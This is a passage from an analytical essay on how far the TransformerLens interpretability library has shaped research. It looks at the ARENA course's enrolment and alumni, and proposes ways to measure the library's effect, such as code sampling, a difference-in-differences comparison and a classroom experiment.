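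The review describes TransformerLens as a key practical tool for circuit experiments and doesn't discuss the other four libraries. This fits TransformerLens's reputation, but it reflects two reviewers' choice of what to explain. The two larger literature surveys, one covering 184 papers and the other more than 600, classified papers by model size and the kind of access needed.

Counting mentions in papers would miss many uses of these libraries, because many authors describe an intervention mathematically without naming the software. The record of which software was used can be contradictory even for experiments as famous as those on the indirect-object circuit.

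### Teaching as a separate route

Courses can spread a library in ways these counts don't capture well. The best-known example is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a four- to five-week course in London that teaches programming for AI safety research. Its interpretability exercises use TransformerLens, and it also has some nnsight material. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of the curriculum, called TransformerLens "invaluable to the creation of ARENA" in a comment on Manifund. His comment supported the same funding request as Ali's, but he was describing direct experience.

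ARENA's classes are small. ARENA 4.0 had 33 participants in person, and ARENA 5.0 had 28. ARENA 6.0 had 27 in September 2025, and ARENA 7.0 had 29 in January 2026. The eighth round, which ended on 26 June 2026, had 26, according to ARENA. The five rounds had 143 participants in total, which is less than one per cent of the number of TransformerLens downloads in a single week. The exercises are also free online, so the total number of learners is larger.

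A small class can still matter if its members go on to do research. ARENA reports that former participants have joined research programmes such as MATS and LASR, and have worked as engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Ali lists Apollo and METR among the organisations whose code depends on TransformerLens. ARENA graduates may have introduced the library there, but both organisations could easily have adopted it without them.

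These outcomes are weak evidence about the course and even weaker evidence about the library. ARENA selects people who already want to work in AI safety and are able to, and some would have found such jobs without it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critical review of the evidence, credits ARENA with publishing impact reports and notes that programmes that publish them tend to give more modest figures than those that don't. ARENA judges itself on the quality of its participants, their skills, their links with other researchers and their careers, not on the software they use afterwards.

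TransformerLens probably made the course easier to create, but a course also makes its chosen library the default for its students. Someone who learns circuit analysis with TransformerLens has a good reason to use it in their next project, even if nnsight would suit that project better.

### What better evidence would look like

The easiest way to improve the counts would be to read code instead of papers. Someone could take a random sample of interpretability papers from the main conferences and record which libraries their public code imports. They should also note the hardest kind of access to the model's internals that each paper needed, to show whether plain hooks would have been enough. This method would still miss papers without public code, which may differ from the rest.

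That would show what researchers used, but not what difference it made. A stronger test would compare research on a model before and after a library began to support it. The number of papers might rise anyway, so the comparison needs similar models that remained unsupported:

$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

Here $S$ is the number of papers a year on models that gained support, and $U$ is the number on models that didn't. If $S$ rose from 4 to 10 and $U$ from 5 to 8, the estimated effect would be 3 extra papers a year.

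The main difficulty is that maintainers add the models people ask for, so interest in a model can lead to support for it. The formula would then count papers that would have been written anyway as an effect of the library. One check is whether the two groups were already growing at different rates before the library added support. Another is to compare research on single heads, which benefits most from TransformerLens, with simple probing, which barely needs it. If both kinds of research increased equally, the library probably didn't cause the increase.

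Version 3 of TransformerLens offers a better opportunity than most to measure a library's effect on research. Released in April 2026, it roughly doubled the number of supported architectures, including some that few people had requested. It is too early to measure the effect, because many papers based on that release won't appear until 2027. Researchers could also have already studied the same models in nnsight, so the effect of TransformerLens could look small even if having some library mattered a great deal.

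A count of papers can't show whether a library reduces mistakes, but mistakes could be measured directly. The change to layer outputs in version 4.54 of Transformers would be a good test case. Someone could take public experiments that use hand-written hooks, run them on the versions before and after the change, and count how many give different results without an error message.

An experiment with beginners would be more informative than any of these comparisons. A course could give half its students plain PyTorch hooks and half a library, then set both groups the same patching task and record how long they took and how many got the right answer. With 26 students, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in time, about 1.1 standard deviations. Combining several rounds of ARENA could make it possible to detect a difference about half that size.
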